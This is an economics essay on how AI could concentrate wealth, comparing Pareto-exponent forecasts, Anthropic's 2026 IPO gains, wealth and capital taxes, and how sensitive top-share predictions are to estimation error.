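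Trammell and Patel don't expect the distribution of wealth to be stable, because the rich save more and can earn higher returns. Much of a successful company's growth happens while it is still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own it. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and Trammell and Patel expect it to keep rising as more of a company's value comes from technology that outsiders find hard to assess. AI could reverse the trend by making such companies easier to value or by pooling small savings, but they doubt that the gap in returns would disappear.

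Attitudes to risk would also matter. Investors who follow the Kelly rule bet the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. Those who take much less risk grow their wealth more slowly, and those who take much more eventually lose too much to recover. So even if everyone saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, people who roughly followed the Kelly rule would almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

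Small gaps are enough if they last. Suppose the richest 1% begin with 40% of all wealth, and their wealth keeps growing faster than everyone else's:

| Years | Share with a gap of 1 point a year | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 25 | 46% | 52% | 70% |
| 50 | 52% | 64% | 89% |
| 100 | 64% | 83% | 99% |

Over long periods, permanent differences in growth rates spread fortunes apart far more than random yearly shocks of the same size. If people's growth rates differ permanently with a standard deviation of one percentage point, their fortunes spread apart as much in a century as they would with independent yearly shocks with a standard deviation of ten points.

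What happens to α depends on who has the advantage. If a fixed group of patient owners all grow at the same higher rate, their fortunes keep the same proportions to each other. An economist who measured α only among the richest would see no change while the group came to own everything. But if returns keep rising with wealth, α itself falls. Suppose each tenfold increase in wealth adds one percentage point to a fortune's yearly growth. Then the logarithm of every fortune, measured from the threshold, grows by 0.43% a year, and α shrinks at the same rate:

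α after t years = α today × e^(−0.0043t)

Starting from 1.5, α would reach 1.2 after 51 years and 1 after 93 years. Nothing in this process stops it at 1, so it would fall to 0.5 after about 250 years, when the richest person would own about 60% of all wealth.

The loss or division of large fortunes is the main thing that could stop this. If the tail follows α = d/g, where g is now the growth advantage of large fortunes and d is the yearly rate at which they break up, then a two-point advantage and a 3% breakup rate give a stable α of 1.5. With a 1% breakup rate, the fortunes would grow faster than they broke up, and there would be no stable distribution with a finite average. Trammell and Patel expect breakups to become rarer because heirs who waste a fortune could never earn it back, so families would make more use of trusts that prevent heirs from spending it.

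### Does capital's share have to reach 100%?

There is little historical evidence that inequality spirals upwards. *Testing Piketty's Hypothesis on the Drivers of Income Inequality* (Góes, 2025) examined 18 advanced economies over 30 years and found no evidence that a larger gap between r and g raised income inequality or capital's share of income. Changes in saving and diminishing returns to capital seem to have offset the effect of a larger gap. Trammell and Patel largely agree about the past, so the dispute is over whether AI would end those diminishing returns.

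Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that AI would reduce workers' share of income to zero. That would require either machines that perfectly replace people in every task or capital that grows without limit relative to labour. Capital can keep growing this way only if the return on one more machine always exceeds depreciation plus the return savers require for waiting. Rapid progress makes this harder because existing machines lose value when better ones appear. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers require a 3% return, a new machine must earn more than 33% a year, however many machines already exist.

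Albrecht describes three possible outcomes. Capital's share could stay at its historical 30–40%, rise and then stop at perhaps 70% or 80%, or approach 100%. Albrecht complains that Trammell and Patel go straight to the last one.

The example supports Albrecht more strongly than the 70–80% figure suggests, because that figure is a share of income before depreciation. Suppose capital receives 75% of output and has to earn 33% a year, with 30 of those points going to replace worn-out or obsolete machines. Depreciation then takes 68% of output. Of the remaining 32%, workers get 25 points and owners get 7, so the net capital share is only about 21%. This is an extreme case, since buildings and power stations last much longer than AI chips. But a high capital share in the national accounts wouldn't necessarily mean owners had much more to spend or reinvest.

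However, obsolete machines lose value because newer ones do more for the same price, so a constant amount of saving buys more computing power every year. The capital stock could keep becoming more capable even if its dollar value stopped growing, and workers' share could keep falling for as long as that progress continued.

A limit on capital's share of income also doesn't limit how concentrated its ownership becomes. In the table above, a group with a lasting advantage of two points comes to own nearly all wealth whether capital receives 40% or 100% of income. If capital's share stopped rising at 75%, the group's share of income would stop rising at 75% plus whatever its members earned in wages. Albrecht's reply is therefore a good reason to expect less extreme income inequality than Trammell and Patel do, but the wealth exponent could keep falling.

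Trammell and Patel propose a global, highly progressive tax on capital. Albrecht objects that savers would respond by building fewer machines, which would lower wages for as long as people still worked. Even a proportional levy could limit how concentrated wealth becomes. Suppose the government took 1% of everyone's wealth each year and divided the money equally, and people saved what they received. The 1% of people with a two-point advantage would end up with about half of all wealth instead of nearly all of it. With a 3% levy, they would end up with about 3%.

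### Inequality that rises and then falls back

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider scenarios in which inequality peaks during the transition. They separate three sources of income: human thinking, AI software, and physical capital such as robots and computing hardware. They assume that ownership is most concentrated for AI software, followed by physical capital and then human skill.

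| Scenario | Long-run income shares | Inequality without new policies |
|---|---|---|
| AI remains a tool for people | Workers and physical capital share income, and AI software's share goes to zero | Rises, then falls towards its earlier level |
| AI fully automates some essential tasks | The same | Rises for longer, then falls towards its earlier level |
| AI can do all essential tasks | Physical capital's share approaches 100% | May overshoot, then stays high, at the level for physical capital |

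AI software's share goes to zero in every row because income goes to whatever is scarce. Developers can copy software almost without limit, so people or hardware eventually hold back production. If this is right, an exponent fitted to the owners of AI developers during a boom would overstate long-run concentration. The ownership of chips, data centres and robots would be a better guide.

The temporary peak could last much longer when measured by α than by other measures. Far enough into the tail, the source of income with the lowest exponent dominates, as with industries and firm sizes. Suppose income from physical capital has an α of 1.5 and income from AI software has an α of 1.1, with no link between who receives them. If AI software provides 20% of world income, it matters more than physical capital among the richest few hundred thousand people. If it provides 5%, it matters more only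 among the richest few hundred. A fall from 20% to 5% would therefore reduce overall inequality a great deal, but α at the very top might not change.

Growiec and colleagues measure inequality by the variance of incomes and endowments, not by α. They also assume that inequality within each source of income stays constant, which builds the fixed-distribution argument into their scenarios. The scenarios show how inequality changes when income moves from one source to another, but they can't test whether the ownership of capital would become more concentrated.

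In another scenario, AI systems come to own capital themselves. Inequality among people could then decline, but only because people would own a vanishing share of the economy. A Pareto exponent estimated from household data would not capture most of this change.

### A simulated economy after automation

Wossnig's simulation lets the ownership of capital change. Its 2,000 households differ in their returns, and these differences gradually fade. Households also die and give way to newcomers with little wealth, at a rate of 2% per period. Over 600 periods the distribution settles into a roughly Pareto tail with an α of about 1.5. How unequal it is depends mostly on how much returns differ:

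| Standard deviation of returns | Gini coefficient for wealth | Top 1% share | α this share implies under a full Pareto distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.44 | 12% | 1.85 |
| 5 points | 0.63 | 24% | 1.45 |
| 7 points | 0.75 | 39% | 1.26 |

Wossnig also varied eight of the model's parameters together in a version with a wealth tax. Differences in returns had by far the largest effect on the Gini coefficient, followed by how long those differences last.

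So unequal returns don't have to produce endless divergence. In this model, an advantage loses half its size in about eight periods, and turnover breaks up the fortunes it created. If AI made the advantages permanent and trusts prevented the turnover, nothing in the model would stop the divergence. The simulation also assumes that production still needs both workers and machines, even though machines do about 95% of tasks by the end, so it is better evidence about Albrecht's intermediate outcome than about the full automation Trammell and Patel have in mind.

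Another result fits the fixed-distribution argument. When a country's residents, rather than foreigners, own the AI, its Gini coefficient rises from about 0.54 to 0.60, but the top 1% share stays at about 17%. Wossnig explains that the model distributes AI profits in proportion to shareholdings, so all shareholders gain, not just the very richest. Ownership of actual AI companies is far more concentrated, so the simulation probably understates the effect at the top.

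### How to tell the predictions apart

The most useful fact would be how fast today's largest fortunes grow compared with average wealth, after spending, taxes and division among heirs, and whether any faster growth lasts.

| Prediction | Growth of the richest owners' wealth | Path of α |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed distribution | The same as average | Constant |
| Hanson | Faster or slower by chance, with no permanent advantage | Falls to about 1, then stops |
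| Trammell and Patel | Faster, decade after decade | Falls past 1, or stays constant among the richest while they come to own everything |

Tracking α itself would take too long to test these predictions. Frøseth's steady yearly estimates for Norway use the top 20% of the rich list, at most 80 fortunes, so each has a standard error of about 0.15. If returns had risen by one percentage point for each tenfold increase in wealth, α would have fallen only from 1.30 to 1.22 between 2011 and 2025. That is about half the standard error, so the fall could easily go undetected. Hanson's prediction would also be indistinguishable from Trammell and Patel's until α got close to 1.

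Tracking the same owners over time would give an answer sooner. An advantage of two percentage points a year adds up to about 20% over a decade. If 400 fortunes each fluctuated independently by 20% a year, their average growth over ten years would have a standard error of only about 3%. The real error would be larger, because many of the richest people own shares in the same few companies. Researchers would have to choose the owners at the start and keep tracking those who later dropped off the list, since a list of current billionaires leaves out everyone who lost a fortune.

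Even a large advantage over one decade might only reflect a one-time revaluation of AI companies by investors. Under the fixed-distribution argument, the advantage should disappear once the transition is over. Hanson's forecast allows large gains and losses, but the people who were ahead after the first decade should have no special advantage in the next. If the same owners and their heirs or trusts kept increasing their lead over several decades, only Trammell and Patel's prediction would fit.

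## From AI company revenue to the incomes and fortunes of people

The three predictions for an automated economy are about people's wealth, but most of the data on AI so far are about companies' revenue. To estimate wealth from revenue, a forecaster needs to know how much of the revenue becomes profit, who owns the companies and what else the owners earn. Each of these can change the Pareto exponent α.

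### Revenue and profit

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But its operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, so an operating profit of $974 million turned into an operating loss of $567 million.

Whether Anthropic made a profit also depends on what counts as a cost. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations, it had a margin of 15%, or a profit of about $2.6 billion. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Excluding stock-based pay is especially misleading in a forecast about households, because such pay is one of the main ways AI companies make people rich.

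Amazon, Google and Microsoft also take part of Anthropic's revenue as fees on sales through their cloud marketplaces. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so they came to at least 16% of revenue. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Fitting an exponent to revenue counts all this money as Anthropic's.

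If every firm kept the same fraction of its revenue as profit, profits would have the same α as revenue. Fixed costs, such as the cost of training a model, make profits more concentrated. Suppose five firms each keep 40% of their revenue after serving customers, and each then spends $10 billion on training:

| Revenue ($ billion) | Profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30 |
| 50 | 10 |
| 33.3 | 3.3 |
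| 25 | 0 |
| 20 | −2 |

The largest firm has 44% of the revenue but 73% of the net profit. Among firms so large that the $10 billion fixed cost hardly matters, profits would have the same α as revenue. Among smaller firms, an estimate of α from profits would be too low. For example, where profit equals the fixed cost, the slope on a log-log plot is only half of α.

### Profit and social gain

Companies usually keep only a small part of the value that their inventions create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total gains from new technology between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. In this estimate, innovators start with about 7% of the gain from an invention, and their profits then shrink by about 20% a year as competitors catch up. If we discount future gains at 9% a year, for example, innovators'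 share of the total is

7% × 9 ÷ (9 + 20) = 2.2%

AI companies could keep more or less than this. The best open-weight models are only about half a year behind the leading closed ones on some tasks, and prices are falling, so profits from a given model could fade much faster than 20% a year. If they faded by 75% a year, the share would be about 0.8%. A few developers with no close rivals might instead charge far more at first. If they started with half of the gain and lost 20% of their profits a year, they would keep about 16%. Nordhaus's figure is also an average for an economy that needed workers for nearly everything, so it is weak evidence about an economy that doesn't.

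A monopoly would also change the size of the gain. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which some workers build AI and AI replaces some others. A monopolist charges more for AI than competing firms would, so businesses adopt it more slowly and total output is lower. Wages are also less unequal, because AI displaces fewer workers and the people who can build it are in less demand. But the monopolist's owners receive a profit that competition would have removed.

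If all innovators keep the same fraction of the gains they create, their profits have the same α as those gains, whatever the fraction is. But the fraction does affect how concentrated the total gain is across households. Suppose households benefit from lower prices in proportion to their spending. With Gaillard and colleagues' exponent for American consumption, the top 1% would get 4.6% of that benefit. With their exponent for capital income, estimated from tax records, the top 1% would get 37% of the profits. If the same households are at the top of both distributions, the top 1% would get about 5% of the total gain when innovators keep 2.2% of it, and about 10% when they keep 16%.

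### Two ways to own the same companies

Suppose five AI firms make profits that follow an exact Zipf ranking. In one economy, each firm has a founder who owns 20% of it. In another, everyone invests through an index fund, which holds the same fraction of every firm. The fund's five largest investors own from 1% down to 0.34% of it, following a rank-size law with an α of 1.5.

| Rank | Firm's profit ($ billion) | Founder's share ($ billion) | Index investor's share ($ billion) |
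|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 12 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 30 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 20 | 4 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 12 | 2.4 | 0.47 |

The founders' incomes have the same exponent as the firms' profits, while the index investors' incomes have the exponent of their holdings in the fund. If the largest firm took over the market and earned all $137 billion, its founder would receive $27 billion and the other founders nothing. The index investors would receive the same amounts as before. Under index ownership, a forecaster who predicted the firms' exponent perfectly would therefore learn nothing about inequality among the firms' owners.

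Index funds do not necessarily make ownership equal. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the shares in listed companies, which implies an α of about 1.15 if the whole distribution is Pareto. Trammell and Patel report that 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022. Ownership of private companies is even more concentrated, though small investors can own part of one indirectly through a listed company that has invested in it, as Microsoft has in OpenAI.

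### The heavier tail governs

A founder's wealth is the value of the company multiplied by the fraction the founder owns, and a household's income is its wages plus its returns on capital. If two independent quantities have Pareto tails with different exponents, their product and their sum both have Pareto tails with the lower exponent.

For a sum, the reason is that a very large total nearly always comes from one very large part, and the heavier tail produces far more very large values. For a product, suppose X has exponent a and Y has a higher exponent b, and both have a threshold of 1. For any particular value y, the product exceeds x when X exceeds x/y, which has a probability of

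(x/y)^(−a) = y^a × x^(−a)

Averaging over y changes only the first factor, which becomes b/(b − a). With a = 1.2 and b = 2, multiplying X by Y makes very large values 2.5 times as common but leaves the exponent at 1.2.

A founder can't own more than 100% of a company, so ownership fractions have no heavy tail. If these fractions are unrelated to company size, founders' fortunes have the same α as company values. In practice, founders sell shares to finance growth, so they usually own smaller fractions of larger companies. Suppose a typical founder owns 20% of a company worth $1 billion, but only 1.4% of one worth $1.4 trillion, about what each of Anthropic's co-founders owns. If the fraction follows a straight line on logarithmic axes between those two points, a founder's fortune rises with company value to the power 0.63. With company values following Zipf's law (α = 1), founders' fortunes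 then have an α of about 1.6. One company is not enough to establish this pattern, but the example shows how an α of 1 for companies could produce an α for wealth close to those in household data.

The rule fails for the index fund because the two quantities are no longer independent across households. The same market return multiplies every investor's holding. A single giant company may determine whether that return is good or bad, but it makes all investors richer or poorer by the same proportion.

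For the sum of wages and capital income, the rule means that the very top of the income distribution will have the exponent of capital income, which has by far the heavier tail in Gaillard and colleagues' data. Even a large change in wages would therefore have little effect on α far enough up. The rule describes only the far tail, so wages may still matter more among people who earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

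### Who gained from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each on 19 November 2026. The largest holdings were worth roughly the following at that price:

| Holder | Value |
|---|---|
| Employees' options and other share-based pay | $235 billion |
| Amazon | $161 billion |
| Google | $147 billion |
| Seven co-founders together | $140 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion |

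The figures for Amazon and Google are Lichtenberg's. The employees' figure uses the share and option counts in Cameron (2026), *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, and subtracts the average of $2.91 that employees pay to turn an option into a share. The last two rows use share counts from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*.

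The gains depended heavily on when people invested:

| Holder | Price paid | Value at $83 a share, per dollar paid |
|---|---|---|
| Employees with options | $2.91 a share | $29 |
| Amazon | About $18 billion in total | $9 |
| Google, before the listing | About $23 billion in total | $6 |
| Investors in May and June 2026 | $58.90 a share | $1.41 |
| Buyers in the listing | $83 a share | $1 |

Investors who bought in the listing had gained 17% by the end of the first day, when the price was $97.17. Amazon could also convert loans into shares worth another $128 billion. A Pareto exponent for the value of AI companies can't predict such differences between investors, since they all owned parts of the same company.

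Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic belong to their shareholders. If those shareholders were all Americans, and owned the two companies in the same proportions as American households own listed shares in general, the richest 1% of households would have an average of about $125,000 each from the stakes, and the poorest half would have less than $50 each.

The employees' gains were also very unequal. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, with an average holding worth over $40 million. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 of them held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million, which implies an α of about 0.67 between those levels. Fore puts the number above $100 million at 400 or more, which would raise α to at most 0.85. Both values are below 1, so the tail must thin out soon above $100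 million. If α stayed at 0.67, about four people would have more than $200 billion each, and their combined holdings would be over three times the total share-based pay of all employees.

The tail ends with the nearly equal fortunes of seven co-founders, who each own between 232 million and 244 million shares, worth about $20 billion. In a Zipf ranking, the largest of the seven fortunes would be seven times the smallest, but here it is only 5% larger. The founders' agreement on how to divide the company evidently mattered more than any process of random growth. Fore also reports that they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. This would leave each with about $4 billion at the offer price and make the tail thinner, because only the richest made the pledge.

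### Executive pay and employee shares

Company size also affects personal incomes through pay. *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, a 2008 paper by Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier, offers an explanation for Gabaix's finding that chief executives' pay rises with the cube root of firm size. In their model, firms compete for managers who differ slightly in talent. A slightly better manager is worth more to a larger firm, so the largest firms hire the best ones. Gabaix and Landier estimate that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise the firm's value by only 0.016%, but that is $160 million at a company worth $1 trillion.

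Pay in the model depends on the size of other firms as well as the manager's own:

pay = constant × (size of a typical large firm)^(2/3) × (size of own firm)^(1/3)

If all large firms grow eightfold, rather than just one, rival firms can also offer much more, so pay rises eightfold everywhere instead of doubling. Gabaix and Landier use this to explain why American chief executives' pay rose about sixfold between 1980 and 2003, along with the value of large companies.

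An AI boom that raised all large firms' values by the same percentage would therefore raise executives' incomes a great deal without changing the Pareto exponent, α, of those incomes. If α stayed at 3, the top 1% of executives would receive about 5% of all executive pay.

The model doesn't fit shares given to early employees, because it assumes firms set pay after the market knows how large each firm is. Anthropic granted many of its options when it was worth a small fraction of its present value. An early employee's shares rise in direct proportion to the company's value, not with its cube root as pay does in the model. Among people who joined AI start-ups and received similar stakes, fortunes would have roughly the same Pareto exponent as the firms' values.

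### If existing wealth determines who controls AI

All these calculations start from companies. Maresca instead starts from what households own when AI replaces workers. In the model in Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI takes over all human work, and households receive the income from this "AI labour" according to their wealth at that moment. A household with wealth k receives an amount proportional to

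k^λ

and the model then scales all the amounts so that they add up to the total. With λ = 0, every household receives the same amount. With λ = 1, a household that is 10% richer receives 10% more. With a higher λ, the rich receive more than in proportion to their wealth.

Raising a Pareto quantity to the power λ divides its exponent by λ, so if wealth has the exponent α, AI labour has the exponent α/λ. Starting from an α of 1.4 for wealth, the results are:

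| λ | α for AI labour | Top 1% share | Richest person's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tail | 1% | Almost nothing |
| 1 | 1.4 | 27% | 0.04% |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 52% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.7 | Over 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | 0.35 | Over 99.9% | 81% |

The first three top shares assume a full Pareto distribution. The other figures for λ above 0 use a rank-size law for 8.2 billion people.

Concentration rises very quickly once λ is above 1. If λ reaches 1.4, α falls to 1 and the richest few people determine the result. Maresca ran the model with λ at 0, 1, 2 and 4. High values don't produce concentration there, because the model's households all save alike and end up with equal shares. The main results are about interest rates. Households save more in the hope of controlling more AI labour, although none gets ahead, and with λ = 1 this competition raises the one-year rate from about 3% to 10–16%.

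Maresca thinks that λ may well be significantly greater than 1, but does not estimate it. It could be, because the rich can invest in private companies early and might use political influence to get access to scarce computing power. But if anyone can buy shares in AI companies or data centres at the market price, an extra dollar buys the same amount of AI for everyone, and λ should be close to 1. The model also assumes the total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can gain control of more only if others have less. But people can finance new data centres, which would make the competition less severe.

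Control and income can also be distributed differently, although they are the same in the model. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. The seven co-founders own only about 10% of the company's shares but control it through one special share. An estimate of λ from voting power would therefore greatly overstate how concentrated the income from Anthropic is.

If λ is below 1, AI labour has a thinner tail than wealth. The richest households' total income would then have the same exponent as their other capital income, because the heavier tail determines the exponent of the sum. A fairly equal distribution of AI labour could greatly reduce inequality among most people without changing α at the top.

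### Smaller wage gaps and larger wealth gaps

AI could narrow wage inequality while widening wealth inequality. *AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an International Monetary Fund study, simulates this using data on 28,588 British workers. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income have jobs in which AI can do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. AI would therefore lower demand mainly for well-paid workers. But those workers also own the most stock, so they gain most when the return on capital rises.

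Researchers adapted Moll and colleagues' automation model to Britain and compared the model's long-run states before and after AI. In the main scenario, they assumed that AI raises capital's share of income between 2014 and 2048 by as much as automation did between 1980 and 2014. The next table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Scenario | Capital share | Gini for wages | Gini for wealth |
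|---|---|---|---|
| Past automation | +5.5 | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI replaces workers in exposed tasks | +5.5 | −1.73 | +7.18 |
| AI also makes some workers more valuable | +5.5 | −0.22 | +7.16 |
| Firms choose how much AI to adopt | +10.2 | −3.91 | +13.67 |

The last scenario has the largest effects because firms save the most money by automating expensive work. In the third scenario, the workers whose jobs fit best with AI already earn more than average, so most of the fall in wage inequality disappears. Wealth inequality rises by about the same amount either way.

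The increase in wealth inequality therefore looks more robust than the decrease in wage inequality, though both depend on a model in which workers can't change occupation and AI creates no new kinds of work. The data also leave out entrepreneurs and the self-employed, who own many of the largest fortunes. Gini coefficients cover the whole distribution, so these changes can't be converted directly into changes in α. But falling wage inequality would be poor evidence that AI's returns were spreading widely, because wealth inequality could be rising at the same time.

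### Taxes and public stakes

A tax changes α only if its rate keeps rising far up the tail. Suppose all pre-tax incomes follow a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.2, so the top 1% receive 46% of income. A flat tax of 20% multiplies every income by 0.8 and leaves α the same. If the government divides the revenue equally, the top 1% share falls to 37%. A progressive tax could instead raise α to 1.5 by reducing an income of x times the threshold to x^0.8 times the threshold. Someone at ten times the threshold would then pay 37% of their income, and someone at a thousand times would pay 75%. Real income taxes usually have a top rate, so they act like a flat tax among the very rich, apart from their slower effects on how fortunes grow.

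Rockall and colleagues also simulated a 15% capital tax that funds a universal basic income. It lowers the wealth Gini by 3.74 points, little more than a quarter of the increase that AI causes when firms choose how much of it to adopt. It also lowers output by 26.9%. Since AI raises output by 20.7% in that scenario, output would end up about 12% lower than before AI. The loss is very large for a 15% tax because firms use less capital of every kind as well as less AI. A model in which investment reacted less to taxes would give a much smaller loss.

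Taxing only AI profits would avoid part of that cost, but at first the profits may be too small to fully compensate the workers whom AI replaces. In Jackson and Kanik's model with a monopoly, profits initially grow more slowly than those workers' losses, so until AI becomes more productive, the government must also tax the people whose skills go into building it.

The government could also own part of the companies. If it held 20% of every AI firm and divided the income equally, the immediate effect would be to lower the top share but leave α unchanged among private owners, as the 20% flat tax would. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) gives reasons why public stakes might still work better than taxes. A new government can cut a tax rate more easily than it can give away shares. Companies also avoid tax so that they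 can pay their shareholders more, and as a shareholder the public would receive part of that money.

Broader ownership might even increase the amount to share. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, finds that automation lowers long-run consumption and capital in a scenario with concentrated ownership, and raises both in one with broader ownership. The scenarios also differ in productivity and in how quickly old equipment becomes obsolete, so ownership explains only part of the difference in outcomes. A rough comparison with American data puts the present economy near the boundary between the two.

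How the government gets its shares matters as much as how many it has. If it borrows to buy them at the market price, the sellers receive equal value in cash, so their fortunes don't shrink. The public gains only if the shares later earn more than the interest on the debt. A one-time tax that companies pay in their own shares, a proposal Dynan and colleagues mention, would transfer wealth immediately, but the government would have to decide which companies count as AI firms.

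The public could own the shares through a national fund or individual accounts. Dynan and colleagues point out that accounts could hold either claims that people can't sell or ordinary shares that they can sell. Claims that nobody can sell would stay equally distributed, but if people could sell, those who needed money would probably sell first, and ownership could become concentrated again.

A fund that bought only listed shares would also miss much of the gain. It could have bought Anthropic shares at $83, after employees' options had risen 29-fold. To share in such gains, it would have to invest in many private companies, most of which may lose money, or receive shares before anyone knows which companies will succeed.

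## A worked forecast, and how much it changes with the exponent

Suppose a forecaster knows how AI's returns will reach households and only needs to forecast the share of those gains that goes to the top 0.01% of recipients. Gains are the extra pre-tax income that people receive in one year because of AI, and a recipient is anyone who gets some of it. If 100 million people receive $1 trillion between them, the top 0.01% are the 10,000 people who gain most.

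The forecast assumes that all the gains follow one strict Pareto distribution, from the smallest recipient up. With p = 0.0001, the top-share formula gives:

| α | Share of the top 0.01% | Data with a similar exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | Wealth in Australia and the Netherlands |
| 1.5 | 4.6% | American incomes since about 1985 |
| 1.4 | 7.2% | American household wealth |
| 1.2 | 21.5% | American capital income since 1985, from tax records |
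| 1.1 | 43% | American capital income in a household survey |
| 1.05 | 64% | Sales of American corporations, and spending by AI companies' customers |

If the gains come mostly from owning capital, an α of about 1.4 is a reasonable starting point. Gaillard and colleagues estimate roughly that value for American wealth. *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents across Time and Space* (de Vries and Toda, 2020) reports a median of 1.46 for capital income, based on household surveys from 52 countries. The central forecast is therefore that the 10,000 people would receive 7.2% of the gains, an average of $7.2 million each. With an α of 1.05, they would average $64 million.

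The 80/20 rule, in which a fifth of people own 80% of the wealth, corresponds to an α of about 1.16, according to *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025). That exponent would put the forecast at 28%, four times the central figure.

### How sensitive the forecast is

Taking logs of the top-share formula gives

ln(share) = (1 − 1/α) × ln(p)

and differentiating with respect to α gives

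change in ln(share) per unit of α = ln(p)/α²

For the top 0.01%, ln(p) is −9.21, so raising α from 1.4 to 1.41 lowers the forecast by nearly 5% of its value. The same 0.01 increase lowers it by about 7% when α starts at 1.1 and by about 2% when α starts at 2.

The error is also larger for smaller groups. For the top 1%, ln(p) is −4.61, so a given error in α has half the effect on the log of the share that it has for the top 0.01%. An error in α that puts the forecast of the top 1% share off by a factor of two therefore puts the forecast of the top 0.01% share off by a factor of four.

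### Sampling error

Multiplying the standard error of a Hill estimate from k observations, α/√k, by the sensitivity gives the approximate standard error of the log of the forecast:

|ln(p)| ÷ (α√k)

With 400 observations and an estimated α of 1.4, the standard error of α is 0.07 and the 95% range is 1.26 to 1.54. Across that range, the forecast share of the top 0.01% falls from 15% to 4%. Estimating that share to within about 10% of its value would take about 17,000 observations, all from a true Pareto tail.

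Surveys can be less precise than their size suggests, because of how they select and weight households. For German wealth, Hu estimates an α of 1.60 with a standard error of 0.13. If AI gains had the same distribution as German wealth, the forecast would be 3.1%, with a 95% range from 1.4% to 9.5%.

With 34 observations, the number of AI start-ups in The Information's revenue count, the range for α is 0.93 to 1.87. The formula gives a forecast of 1.4% at the upper end and an impossible 200% at the lower end. A rank-size law for exactly 100 million recipients gives about 69% at the lower end. So the forecaster could say only that the top 0.01% will get between about 1% and 70% of the gains.

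### Averaging over an uncertain exponent

Suppose a forecaster thinks α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.6. The average α, 1.4, gives a share of 7.2%. But the share is 21.5% if α is 1.2 and 3.2% if α is 1.6, and the average of those two shares is about 12%.

Taleb and Douady show that any uncertainty about α raises the expected share in this way, because the share rises faster as α falls. The second derivative printed in their paper is wrong, but the correct one,

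share × ln(p) × (ln(p) − 2α)/α⁴

is also always positive. The increase in the expected share is roughly half this number multiplied by the variance of α. Small errors therefore matter little. The sampling error from 400 observations raises the expected share only from 7.2% to 7.7%. An uncertainty three times as large has about nine times the effect.

The 12% is an average of two possible outcomes, neither of which is close to 12%. It is the right figure for, say, budgeting the expected revenue from a tax on the top 0.01%, if the total gain is known. For most other purposes, reporting both outcomes would be more informative.

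The total may not be known, however. Taleb (2016) shows in *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws* that uncertainty about α also raises the expected mean. If the smallest recipient's gain is fixed, the average gain is 6 times that amount when α is 1.2 and 2.7 times when α is 1.6, so the more concentrated outcome also has a larger total. The top 0.01% would receive 16% of all the dollars expected across the two outcomes.

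In an earlier note, *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents*, Taleb (2012) goes further and argues that the lowest possible exponent determines the far tail, however unlikely it is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that α is 1.6 and a 10% chance that it is 1.2. The 1.2 case then accounts for most of the expected recipients of gains above 243 times the smallest gain, and for 82% of those above 10,000 times.

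The mathematics is right, but it describes an average over the forecaster's beliefs. In the actual economy, α would still most likely be 1.6. The argument is also hard to use, because the forecaster has to decide which exponents are possible, and allowing even a small chance that α is 1 or less makes the expected total infinite.

### A cap on the largest gains

A limit on individual gains keeps the total finite. Taleb's 2016 paper discusses wars, which have a maximum possible death toll. The average toll is therefore finite even though the exponent appears to be only about one half. For AI, competition or the size of the economy might limit how much any one person can gain.

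The next table assumes that the smallest recipient gains $1,000 and that gains above the cap never arise, so they do not go to anyone else.

| α | No cap | Cap of $1 billion | Cap of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1.4 | 7.2% | 6.9% | 6.5% |
| 1.2 | 21.5% | 17% | 14% |
| 1.05 | 64% | 32% | 24% |
| 1 | No answer | 38% | 26% |

The cap hardly changes the forecast at α = 1.4, but at α = 1.05 even the higher cap halves it. When α is close to 1, a forecaster would do better to study what might limit the largest gains than to estimate α more precisely. The evidence on such limits is thin, because whatever limits the size of the largest employers might not limit an AI company's profits.

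### Other distributions

A lognormal distribution gives a much lower forecast for the share going to the very top, even when it gives the top 1% the same 27% of the gains as a Pareto distribution with α = 1.4. The top 0.01% get 2.2% of the gains under the lognormal and 7.2% under the Pareto. A forecaster who had data only on the top 1% share could not tell which of these two answers to believe.

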